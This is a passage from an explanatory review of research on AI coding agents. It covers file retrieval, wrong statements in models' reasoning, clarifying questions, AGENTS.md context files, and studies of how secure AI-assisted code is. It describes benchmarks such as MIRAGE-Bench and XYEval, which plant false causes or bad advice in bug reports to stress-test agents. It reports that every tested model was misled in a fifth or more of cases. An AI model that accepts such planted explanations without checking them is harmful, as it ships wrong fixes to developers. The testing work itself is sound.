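These scores describe search tools that return a single ranking. Qin and Xie also examined agents that could search repeatedly, using 287 problems from the first three tasks. An agent running GPT-5.4-mini never touched a relevant file in 35.2 percent of them. For OpenAI's Codex, the figure was 27.2 percent with GPT-5.4 and 29.3 percent with GPT-5.5. All three models are newer than those in *CONTEXTBENCH*, so the difficulty has persisted for at least one generation of models. The agents only had to select files,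 not produce a working fix, so they had no failing tests that might have prompted them to search again. Qin and Xie also warn that their answer key may be missing some useful files.

A small experiment suggests that the agents sometimes stop searching too soon. Qin and Xie tested GPT-5.5 on 45 of the problems, allowing it only to list folders, search, read files and submit a selection. Without any starting files, it reached a relevant file in 51 percent of cases, using an average of 3.7 tool calls. Starting with randomly chosen irrelevant files, it reached a relevant file in 73 percent, using 8.5 calls. Starting with the right files raised the F1 of its final selection from 0.32 to 0.63, but it still included files it did not need or left out some it had been given. Qin and Xie ran each condition only once per problem, so a second run could change these figures noticeably.

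### Wrong statements about code the agent has read

An agent that opens the right file still has to find the relevant passage in it. In the three tasks where Qin and Xie marked the relevant passages, the median passage was 27 lines long and took up 4.7 percent of its file. An agent can also read the right passage and misunderstand it.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran each of four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real issues. The models were an older and a newer one from each of two families, DeepSeek (V3.2 and V4.1-Flash) and Qwen (3.6-27B and 3.8-27B). These models expose their chain of thought, the text they generate before each action. From the 400 runs, a language model extracted 76,537 statements that could be checked against the task, the original repository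 or a library's documentation. An AI agent then looked up the evidence for each one.

Nearly all the statements fall into three classes:

| Class | What the statement is about | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | What the finished program must do | 5.5% |
| Existing code | How the original program, or a library it uses, behaves or is structured | 13.5% |
| Fix mechanism | Whether a particular technique will achieve what is required | 14.7% |

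A fourth class, 2.3 percent of the statements, describes where the existing code falls short of the requirements. The percentages in the table are based on the AI agent's uncorrected verdicts. People checked 896 of the statements it had rejected and agreed with 86.3 percent of the rejections. Correcting for this lowers the overall error rate from 11.2 to 9.6 percent, but the researchers did not look for errors that the AI agent had missed.

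Only 11.3 percent of the confirmed errors referred to something that did not exist or was not the intended object. In most of the others, the model named a real function or file but got its behaviour or scope wrong. In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to validate cache settings and stated that the program would call it when loading the configuration. The program validates only the top-level sections of the configuration, so the new method never ran. A user who checks only that every name in the assistant's explanation exists would miss this error.

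Most wrong statements did no harm. They appeared in 96.7 percent of the successful runs, where the agent later corrected itself or the fix did not depend on them. But Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 failed patches to at least one wrong statement. They then replayed each failed run until just before submission and sent the agent a message correcting the statement. The agent repaired the related defect in 89 percent of 182 such replays, but the whole task passed in only 11.5 percent, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour.

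A short correction from someone who knows the code can be very effective if they can tell which statement matters. The researchers had the failed tests and a corrected patch to guide them. Without those, a user would face about 26 wrong statements for each one that led directly to a defect.

Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, resolved 61 of the 100 tasks, compared with 44 for the older Qwen3.6-27B, but made 2.3 times as many wrong statements. It generated far more reasoning, much of it about how existing code behaves, where mistakes are common. Commercial models generally hide their chain of thought, so the study can't show how they compare.

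The benchmark probably also helps explain the low error rate for requirements. SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail, whereas many messages in Tang and colleagues' chat logs were very short. Even with detailed instructions, misread requirements accounted for a third of the statements that led to defects. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to stop ordinary forum users from creating reserved tags. It considered whether capital letters mattered and wrote "Probably exact." The forum software converts tags to lower case, so anyone could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

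### Information that has to come from the user

The agent could have found the answer to the question about capital letters in the repository. Other answers aren't in any file, such as whether the invoice firm's assistant should skip a customer whose invoice really has no due date.

Search tools handle issues badly when the solution lies outside the repository, for instance in someone else's software or in a mistake by the user. Qin and Xie included 50 such issues and tested whether a tool could recognise them by returning nothing when its best match scored below a threshold. This did more harm than good with all three tools they tried, because a threshold strict enough to catch these issues also suppressed many useful results. A low matching score is therefore a poor signal that the assistant should turn to the user.

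Clarification tests measure whether an assistant asks for missing information. Researchers take a complete task, remove some details from the description, and let the assistant question a simulated user (a script or a language model) that has those details. They can then count how many of the missing details the assistant asks about, how many of its questions are unnecessary, and how often its final code works.

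Some tests also measure how quickly the assistant resolves what is missing. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes short programming problems ambiguous by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. One of its measures is the average conversation turn in which the assistant resolved each missing condition. This average leaves out conditions that the assistant never resolved, so it means little without a measure of how many were resolved. An assistant that asks about one of four conditions in its first message and then starts coding gets a perfect score of 1.

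Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked at the effect of questions on the final code. GPT-5 rewrote real issues so that they lacked certain kinds of information, such as error messages or software versions. On 250 of these shortened issues, an agent that asked nothing resolved 22.4 percent. With the original issues, it resolved 41.6 percent. Questions recovered most of the difference:

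| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |

The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, specifically to write such questions. Its lead over GPT-5 was three issues, so the two are about equal, but CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer questions. Training gave higher rewards for questions that were not already answered in the issue, were specific to that issue, could be answered by the user, and sought information associated with success.

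Error messages and traces had the strongest association with success, but the estimates were uncertain enough that the ranking could change. CLARITI asked about them in 26.4 percent of its questions, compared with 10.2 percent for GPT-5. The association gives some support to pasting logs, at least when the assistant has not reproduced the error itself.

An assistant's questions helped much more when the user could answer them. Someone who reports a bug can usually share an error trace, but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the training reward for answerable questions, the share of issues resolved fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking nothing. They suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the context as well as waste the user's time.

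In this test, GPT-5 played the user and drew its answers from the complete issue. A real user may be busy, may have forgotten, or may mislead the agent with a wrong answer. An AI judge rated only about 37 percent of the questions from either GPT-5 or CLARITI as being about information that was missing and that the complete issue could supply. Because all the questions came before the agent started work, some were about things it might have looked up, such as software versions. An agent that searched first might need fewer than three questions.

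### Interrupting the user or guessing

Even a good question takes the user's time and attention. But if the assistant doesn't ask, it has to guess, and the user may not notice a wrong guess until other code depends on it.

The earlier formula for checking can be adapted to this choice. Let *g* be the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong, *a* the chance that the user can give a correct answer, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

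*g* × *a* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time, a wrong guess takes 40 minutes to fix, and the user knows the answer four times in five. The assistant should then ask if its guess has more than a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess takes only 5 minutes to fix, it should ask only when the guess is more likely wrong than right. Asking can also cause a longer delay, since an agent that stops for an answer while its user is at lunch may lose an hour.

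The assistant has to estimate *g*, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *CONTRA* how hard it is to know when a question is needed. They used 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones, and allowed up to five questions per task. Precision here is the share of questions that uncovered a missing point, and recall is the share of missing points that the questions uncovered. The table converts their results for GPT-5.5 into approximate numbers of questions.

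| Method with GPT-5.5 | Precision | Recall | Questions asked per 100 missing points | Points uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 59.3% | 15.1% | 25 | 15 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 34.3% | 20.3% | 59 | 20 |
| ClarifyGPT | 20.0% | 28.5% | 142 | 29 |
| CONTRA | 50.2% | 36.7% | 73 | 37 |

When GPT-5.5 decided on its own whether to ask questions, it asked few unnecessary ones but missed about 85 percent of the points it should have raised. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent to judge whether user input is needed. ClarifyGPT writes several programs from the same description and asks a question if they behave differently. It uncovered more points, but four out of five of its questions were unnecessary, partly because programs can also differ when one contains a bug.

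CONTRA, the researchers' own method, generates a broad set of questions, each with two plausible answers. It discards any that are irrelevant or that the description already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. Finally, it asks the questions it has kept one at a time, dropping any that the user's replies have made unnecessary.

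For the invoice program, the question might be whether to skip an invoice without a due date or stop with an error. If the inputs include such an invoice, the two groups of programs will behave differently, so the question is worth keeping. If the question were whether to process invoices one by one or in batches, both groups would probably produce the same reminders, and CONTRA would drop the question.

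This shows a question's effect on the program before anyone interrupts the user. But writing and running six programs for each question takes computing time, and it is much easier for the short, self-contained programs in this test than for a change to a large system with a live database. CONTRA still missed 63 percent of the points with GPT-5.5 and 56 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with which its recall was highest.

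Fang and colleagues ran the same test on two agents that developers use, Claude Code and OpenHands, with Qwen3.8-27B as the underlying model. Claude Code's F1 score for asking questions was 9.6 percent and OpenHands's was 10.6 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for CONTRA with the same model. Because the test used Qwen, it doesn't show how Claude Code performs with Anthropic's models.

The researchers have also released CONTRA as a Claude Code plugin that reports which implementation decisions need the user's input. An assistant could use such a report to make a provisional choice, keep working and tell the user what it assumed. This would interrupt the user less than stopping to ask, but a wrong assumption would go uncorrected unless the user read the report and recognised the mistake.

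## Experiments on whether supplied context helps: AGENTS.md files and misleading hints

A developer can answer some of an agent's questions in advance by writing a context file, a set of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session. Codex uses `AGENTS.md`, Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, and Cursor has its own format, called rules. At the invoice firm, such a file might contain the test command and the firm's decision on invoices without a due date. Researchers can test a context file fairly easily by removing it, giving the agent the same task again and comparing the results.

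### What developers put in context files

For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 context files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public repositories. They sorted the instructions into 16 types. Of the files they analysed for content, 75.9 percent contained test procedures, 70.8 percent implementation details and 68.1 percent a description of the architecture. Only 14.8 percent mentioned security and 14.5 percent performance. The median length ranged from about 336 words for Codex to 535 for Copilot, but files varied widely. One had 21 lines in three sections, and another 329 lines in 74 sections.

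Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied Cursor rules in 401 repositories. They labelled the rules of 30 repositories by hand, line by line, and used a Gemini model to label the rest. The lines fell into five themes: project information, conventions, guidelines, directives about the model's own behaviour, and examples. Much of the project information was the kind found in ordinary documentation, such as the libraries used, the setup steps and the purpose of each folder. But many repositories had notes on recent changes, for instance that the project no longer needed two tools. Jiang and Nam point out that an assistant usually can't learn about such changes from the code.

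A typical context file mixes facts that an agent could find in the repository with facts it could not. The experiments below mostly tested whole files, so it is hard to tell what each part contributes.

### Success rates and costs in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* compared three conditions: no context file, a file the agent generated with its own setup command, and the file the project's developers wrote. It used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a developer-written context file, so it could be used only for the first two conditions. The paper introduced a new set for all three conditions, now called CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories.

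They based the new tasks on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that a developer submits for review. Many of these had poor descriptions and no tests. A language model therefore wrote a detailed description of each task and tests for the result, and the researchers corrected the tests for 25 tasks by hand. An agent solved a task if its code passed every test. Each agent had one attempt per task in each condition, with these success rates:

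| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, generated file | CTXBench, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

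On average across the four agents, generated files lowered success by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and by 1.8 points on CTXBench. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. Each figure in the table has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so it could easily shift by that much with a different set of similar tasks. The average differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

The abstract of the paper's February 2026 version states that context files tend to reduce success rates, although in that version's results developer-written files slightly raised them. A later version describes the loss from generated files and the gain from developer-written ones as marginal and not statistically significant, which fits the data better.

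The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on CTXBench. Developer-written files raised it by 19 percent on average. With GPT-5.2, the increase was 42 percent, from 38 to 54 cents. All these increases were statistically significant.

The agents cost more because they followed the instructions in the context files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They did not reach the files that needed changing any sooner, even though almost all the context files generated by three of the four models included an overview of the codebase. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it when its contents were already in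 its context.

When the researchers removed the testing instructions from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per CTXBench task fell from 47 to 37 cents without a significant change in its success rate. The instructions may still be useful, because the experiment measured only whether the code passed the tests for one task. It did not measure security or whether the code followed the project's conventions, which are why many developers write context files.

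A further test helps explain why generated files added so little. The researchers generated a context file as before, then deleted the project's other documentation before the agent began. They left out Claude Code to save money. With the other agents, generated files now improved success by 2.7 percent on average and did better than developer-written ones. This small gain is consistent with generated files largely repeating the existing documentation, which would make them useful only when that documentation is missing. The result may also explain why some developers report good results from generated files, since many small projects have hardly any other documentation.

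### A smaller study with newer models

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no context file, with the whole file always in its context, and with a short hint that it could consult a set of wiki pages, which it opened as needed.

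| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file always in context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to consult as needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study could have detected only a very large one. Most of its 288 scored runs are repeats of the same few tasks, and repeats provide little evidence about how an agent would do on other tasks. In Khatri's simulations, a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. The study could therefore have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points, like the one from developer-written files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*.

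Khatri also examined four failures in which the code missed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. Some of these cases can be read differently. In one, the software had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a request failed. Khatri calls this a poor design choice. A colleague who knew the requirement could have settled that choice in one sentence, so the agent may equally have lacked information about the task, which the project's general context file did not supply. Khatri leaves open whether a task-specific file containing a fact the agent could not infer would have helped.

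### Why some files save time

Not every study has found higher costs. Khatri reports that Lulla and colleagues (2026) measured shorter running times and less generated text when agents had an `AGENTS.md` file. Khatri suggests that this result may differ from that of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* because one study used Codex and the other used Claude. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested Codex with two models and costs rose with both.

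A better explanation may be how much a file's contents differ from what the agent would have done anyway. For example, one of the three repositories Khatri tested, a compiler called opshin, has a test suite that takes over 20 minutes to run, and its context file warns about this. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. It did so 2.44 times with the file always in context and 1.67 times with the wiki page. In both cases, the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to about 34, but the success rate did not clearly improve.

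An agent can find the name of a test command in seconds, but it may have to start the tests and wait to learn that they are slow. The warning was useful because it saved the agent that wait. The evidence is thin, because it rests on five tasks, Khatri found the pattern only after looking through the results, and one of the four tasks with test counts showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Codex showed no such saving, and in the firebase repository, where the tests were fast, Claude Code took longer with the file.

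Both sets of findings can therefore be right. A context file can add to the cost by repeating documentation or asking for additional tests, while a single line in it saves several slow runs. The net effect on cost depends on the project. A file can also change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds, because an agent that wastes half an hour on slow tests may still write the right fix.

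Information about the task itself seems to matter more than context files do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* rewrote the issue descriptions in SWE-bench with the same language-model method it used for CTXBench, adding precise steps to reproduce the problem and a specification of the expected behaviour. With no context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0 to 70.8 percent, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3 to 46.9 percent. These gains are several times the average gain from a developer-written context file.

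These results probably overstate what a user could achieve by writing a better request, because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the correct fix. It was told not to reveal the solution, and the researchers found no leaks in the tenth of the CTXBench tasks they inspected, but a description can show which details matter without giving away the answer. Even so, the comparison suggests that a developer with ten minutes would do better to describe the current problem precisely than to add another overview of the folders to a standing context file.

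### False explanations in bug reports

People who report a bug often add a theory about its cause, and the theory can be wrong. One SWE-bench report concerned `f1_score`, a library function that lets users average F1 scores over selected labels only. With one type of input, it averaged over all labels instead. The reporter believed this happened when the selection included label 0. An agent accepted the explanation and wrote a special rule for label 0, which left the real fault in place.

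Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, turned this kind of mistake into a test. They built each case as follows:

1. They took a real bug report that at least three of five language models had already solved, so that any agent had a fair chance with the original report.
2. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, read the report and the correct fix and wrote two or three sentences blaming a plausible but false cause. The researchers added this explanation to the report.
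3. An agent running GPT-4.1 worked on the altered report. Using o4-mini, the researchers identified the moment when the agent had gathered the relevant information and was ready to act, and cut the session off there.
4. Each model under test received the session up to that moment and produced the next step, with its reasoning.

The o4-mini model then graded the step. The model being tested scored 0 if it accepted the false explanation and acted on it, or produced no usable response. It scored 1 if it showed some doubt but did not reject the explanation. It scored 2 if it expressed clear scepticism, set out to check the claim or began working towards the correct fix on its own.

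Zhang and colleagues publish two figures for each model: the share of zeros, *h*, and the average score, *u*, on a scale from 0 to 1 (half the raw score). The share of cases in which the model earned the top score follows from these:

top scores = 2*u* − (1 − *h*)

For GPT-4o, *h* is 0.348 and *u* is 0.511, so the share is 1.022 − 0.652 = 0.37. The remaining 28 percent of its responses scored 1. The table shows the same calculation for the 11 models with complete results.

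| Model | Misled (score 0) | Partly influenced (score 1) | Resisted (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 31% | 25% |
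| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 23% | 28% |

Every model in the table was misled in at least a fifth of the cases, and none resisted in even half. The order of the models is less certain. On a sample from the whole benchmark, which also covers other kinds of error, o4-mini's grades matched human ones only about 76 percent of the time, so a gap of a few points between models means little. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which could not process some of the longest sessions, scored 0 in only 5 percent of cases. But the same calculation puts about 86 percent of its responses in the middle category, where it neither accepted the explanation outright nor fully resisted it.

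*MIRAGE-Bench* scores a single step, so an agent that starts on the wrong fix gets a 0 even though it might later run the tests, see them fail and change course. *MIRAGE-Bench* also did not test the models on the same sessions without the false explanation, so some of the zeros may be mistakes they would have made anyway. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier and have far stronger successors, so the percentages are best read as results for older models.

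*XYEval* (September 2026) deals with the first of these problems by grading finished fixes. One agent explores a repository and writes plausible bad advice, such as the wrong file, code change or cause. The researchers separate the facts in each bug report from the reporter's suggestions and replace only the suggestions with this advice, so the agent under test gets one coherent message with no contradictory advice. They then use each project's tests to grade the final code, which gives the agent time to discover the error and recover. The paper's subtitle, "Agents say yes to bad advice", summarises its conclusion.

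### Why a wrong explanation does more harm than a wrong file

Unhelpful context does not always make an agent perform worse. In Qin and Xie's small experiment, GPT-5.5 did better when it started with random, irrelevant files, apparently because it searched for longer. Those files came with no claim about where the answer was. A false explanation seems to answer the question, which gives the agent a reason to stop searching. This plausibly explains why the two experiments had different results, but it is not established, because they also used different tasks and models.

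Agents trained to distrust everything users tell them would be harder to mislead, but they would also ignore helpful corrections, like the short, true ones in Wang and colleagues' replays. It would be better for an agent to treat a user's explanation as a hypothesis and test it against the code, which is the behaviour that earns the top score in *MIRAGE-Bench*.

Users can make this easier by separating what they saw from what they think it means. Suppose the developer at the invoice firm writes that `reminders.py` crashes because it can't handle missing dates. The agent then has a complete explanation that points to the wrong file. If the developer instead writes that due dates are missing from every invoice imported since March, and that they don't know why, the agent has a reason to look at `import.py`. The developers in Tang and colleagues' chat logs seldom offered a diagnosis, which gave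 the assistant less information but also made it less likely to repeat their mistakes.

Some wrong explanations come from an assistant, as when it writes progress notes for a new chat and includes a mistaken diagnosis. The next session then starts with a confident, plausible and false account of the cause, much like the ones Zhang and colleagues planted. It also lacks the earlier conversation, which might have shown how weak the evidence was.

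### Instructions that have gone out of date

A context file can mislead an agent in the same way even if every line was true when it was written. Suppose someone had written in the invoice firm's file that the bank sends dates with the day first and that `import.py` reads them correctly. Once the bank changed its format, this would no longer be true, and an agent that trusted it would have reason to look outside `import.py` for the cause of the missing due dates.

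Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers change context files often, mostly by making small additions rather than deletions, so old statements accumulate. Suppose a file contains 50 statements, and each has a 1 percent chance per month of becoming false, independently of the others. After six months, the expected number of false statements is 50 × (1 − 0.99⁶), or about three. The chance that all 50 are still true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The rate will differ in a real file, but a longer file has more statements that can become false and more for a person to reread.

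Developers may add lines to a context file regularly without rereading the rest of it. Jiang and Nam found 374 repositories that kept their Cursor rules in the recommended folder. In 281 of them, developers had changed the folder since creating it, every 16 days on average. In the other 93, about a quarter, nobody had changed it, although some of those folders may have been new. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also rated the typical context file as difficult or fairly difficult to read, using a formula based on word and sentence length, which may not suit lists of commands very well.

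Agents might make up for this by comparing the instructions with the code. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, looked for signs of this in 557 recorded sessions with coding agents. They found 3,033 occasions when an agent searched for, read or wrote documentation. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` accounted for 35.4 percent of these, and the agents' own working notes for another 25.1 percent. API references, traditionally a major concern of documentation research, made up only 1.3 percent.

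Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. Agents were also less likely to run tests in the few steps after consulting a document than at other times. The odds were 61 percent lower even after the researchers allowed for the stage of the work. This does not prove that reading documentation discourages testing, and agents may have compared code with documentation in reasoning that the recorded actions do not show. No one had manually checked the automatic sorting of documents into types. Still, an agent would notice an outdated instruction by comparing it with the code, and the recordings give little sign that agents do this routinely.

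Agents contribute to the problem too. Gao and Chen also examined pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub, 41.5 percent of which changed some documentation. Among those that changed both code and documentation over several commits, the code came first 4.7 times as often as the documentation. Until the documentation is updated, which may never happen, an agent that reads it gets a description of the old code.

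One remedy is to keep fewer facts in the file. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises developers to "admit only evidence tied to the current state" of a project. In the invoice firm's context file, a command that displays the latest bank file would be safer than a sentence describing its date format, because the command will still show the correct format after it changes. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends limiting context files to specific instructions that are not already in the codebase.

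The remaining matters include the firm's decision to send invoices that lack a due date to a person. If this decision is recorded nowhere else, an agent cannot find it by running a command, so it is among the most useful lines the file can contain. But the agent also has nothing to check it against. If the firm changes its mind, the agent will keep following the old decision until a person corrects the file.

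## Experiments with and without an assistant: security, review time and missed errors

An outdated line in a context file does lasting damage only if nobody catches the faulty code that follows from it. Experiments can show how often people catch such faults, because the researchers set the tasks and can recognize a correct answer. The early experiments used assistants from 2022, which were far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are out of date. Their details still matter because people often cite these experiments as evidence for more than they measured.

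### Less secure code and more confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people short programming tasks in which a careless solution leaves a security hole. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and 15 percent programmed professionally. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's later agent. Participants could copy code from the assistant's separate panel into their solutions. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web.

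The researchers graded the solutions by hand. They discarded one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague. The table shows how many participants wrote a fully secure solution to each of the other five.

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a digital key (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
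| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, as in 7,000,000 (C) | 21% | 14% |

Overall, 19 percent of the solutions were fully secure with the assistant and 31 percent without it. Perry and colleagues call the difference significant in their abstract, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. When they analysed all five tasks together, allowing for student status, programming experience and security classes, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution, with a *p*-value of 0.056. This means that if the assistant made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur 5.6 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent limit. No single task's result met the stricter limit the researchers set because they were running several tests.

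The paper's text and results table also disagree about the database task. The text says that 7 percent of the group without an assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. The table gives 21 percent, and the group's results add up to 100 percent only with that figure. Using it narrows the gap with the assisted group, at 36 percent, from 29 percentage points to 15.

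Participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, in every task. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Participants who trusted the assistant less wrote more secure code. In the folder task, assisted participants with secure solutions rated their trust in the security of its code at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure solutions. Distrust may have led people to check more, or people who already knew about security may have both distrusted the assistant and written better code.

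Confidence was also a poor guide to checking in the survey of researchers who program. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between respondents' confidence in their evaluation of the output and the checks they reported. Respondents who were more confident in their evaluation tended to be more confident in the tool and in their own ability to do the task.

One of Perry and colleagues' participants checked the assistant's code and still submitted an insecure solution. The assistant's solution to the signing task lacked a line that loads a library. The participant found this from the error message, added the line, wrote tests and submitted the solution once it passed them. The tests checked that the code signed messages correctly but did not check its security. The most common security fault in this task was a poor source of random numbers, which ordinary tests of the output would not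 reveal.

### A smaller effect in *Lost at C*

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. The program stores its items as a linked list, a chain of records that each contain the memory address of the next. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions and were given basic tests. Half of them received Copilot-style suggestions as they typed, generated by code-cushman-001, a fast but less capable version of Codex.

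Three of the researchers then read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security weaknesses. Their main statistical test did not ask whether the assistant made the code any worse. It asked whether they could rule out a rise of more than 10 percent. If *m*₁ is the average number of severe weaknesses per line with the assistant and *m*₀ the average without it, they tried to rule out

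*m*₁ > 1.10 × *m*₀

They succeeded for functions that compiled (*p* = 0.04) and narrowly failed for functions that also passed the basic tests (*p* = 0.06). In both comparisons, the assisted students' code had fewer severe weaknesses per line, by up to 22 percent.

Counting weaknesses per line favours whoever writes longer code, and the assisted students wrote an average of 281 lines to the other group's 248. But functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe weaknesses with the assistant and 2.09 without it. The assistant had little effect on how error-prone each function was, but it helped students complete more of them, 204 against 139. The assisted students' programs therefore contained 451 severe weaknesses in total, compared with 290.

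The researchers also traced the source of all 564 weaknesses, severe or not, in the assisted students' code. The students had written 63 percent of them themselves, and 36 percent came from suggestions. These figures are close to each source's share of the lines, so the students and the model introduced weaknesses at about the same rate per line.

When storing an item, the program should copy its name, but many students stored only the name's memory address. If the program later frees that memory, the address no longer leads to valid data. Twenty-four assisted students had this error in their final code, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. The assistant offered these 24 students code with the error 230 times in total, and they accepted it less than a quarter of the time. The rejections do not show that anyone spotted the error, because students could reject a suggestion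 by continuing to type.

Sandoval and colleagues also had Codex models write the whole program unaided. In the five of these programs they audited, functions that compiled averaged 2.02 severe weaknesses, slightly fewer than the assisted students' functions. Five programs are too few for a firm comparison, but the result does not suggest that the students were filtering out the model's security errors.

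### Why the two results differ

The choice of task probably matters most. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from the assistant in their one C task, and noted that this agreed with Sandoval and colleagues' result. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, a secure solution often depended on choosing the right library or a standard safe method. Participants without an assistant could come across these while searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that participants with an assistant may have searched less. In C, the typical error is leaving out a check on a memory address, and both students and the model make it.

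Other differences between the studies could have widened or narrowed the gap in their results. Sandoval and colleagues used a less capable model, which should have made its suggestions worse, but their students had two weeks and ready-made tests. Perry and colleagues counted people who produced a secure solution, whereas Sandoval and colleagues counted weaknesses per line. Both samples were small enough that chance could explain part of the gap. Neither paper reports rerunning either design with only one of these features changed, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgment.

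Neither team measured how closely participants read the code. A secure solution may come from careful reading, a good suggestion or what the participant already knew. Perry and colleagues compared the final solutions with the assistant's output and found that 87 percent of the secure ones involved substantial edits. Careful users may have repaired the assistant's code, or they may have written most of the code themselves.

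### A fifth of the session spent verifying

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured checking more directly. It recorded 21 programmers at a large organisation using Copilot, as it was in August 2022, on tasks of up to 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled what they had been doing in each short segment, choosing from 12 activities such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, or thinking about and verifying a suggestion.

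Verifying suggestions took up 22.4 percent of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code came second, at 14.1 percent. The share spent verifying varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. This share is approximate because each segment could have only one label, and the label for verifying covered thinking about a suggestion as well as testing whether it was right.

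The recordings also show why acceptance is a poor measure of trust. In 61 segments, programmers accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to return to it. Some wanted to see the code with syntax colouring, and others wanted to see where the next few suggestions would lead. They later edited 53 percent of these suggestions, compared with 18 percent of those they had verified before accepting. A log of acceptances alone would make these programmers look careless, although many of them checked the code afterwards.

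Mozannar and colleagues had no group working without Copilot and did not assess how well the programmers detected errors. Their result shows that checking was a large part of the work, but not how much of that checking was useful.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

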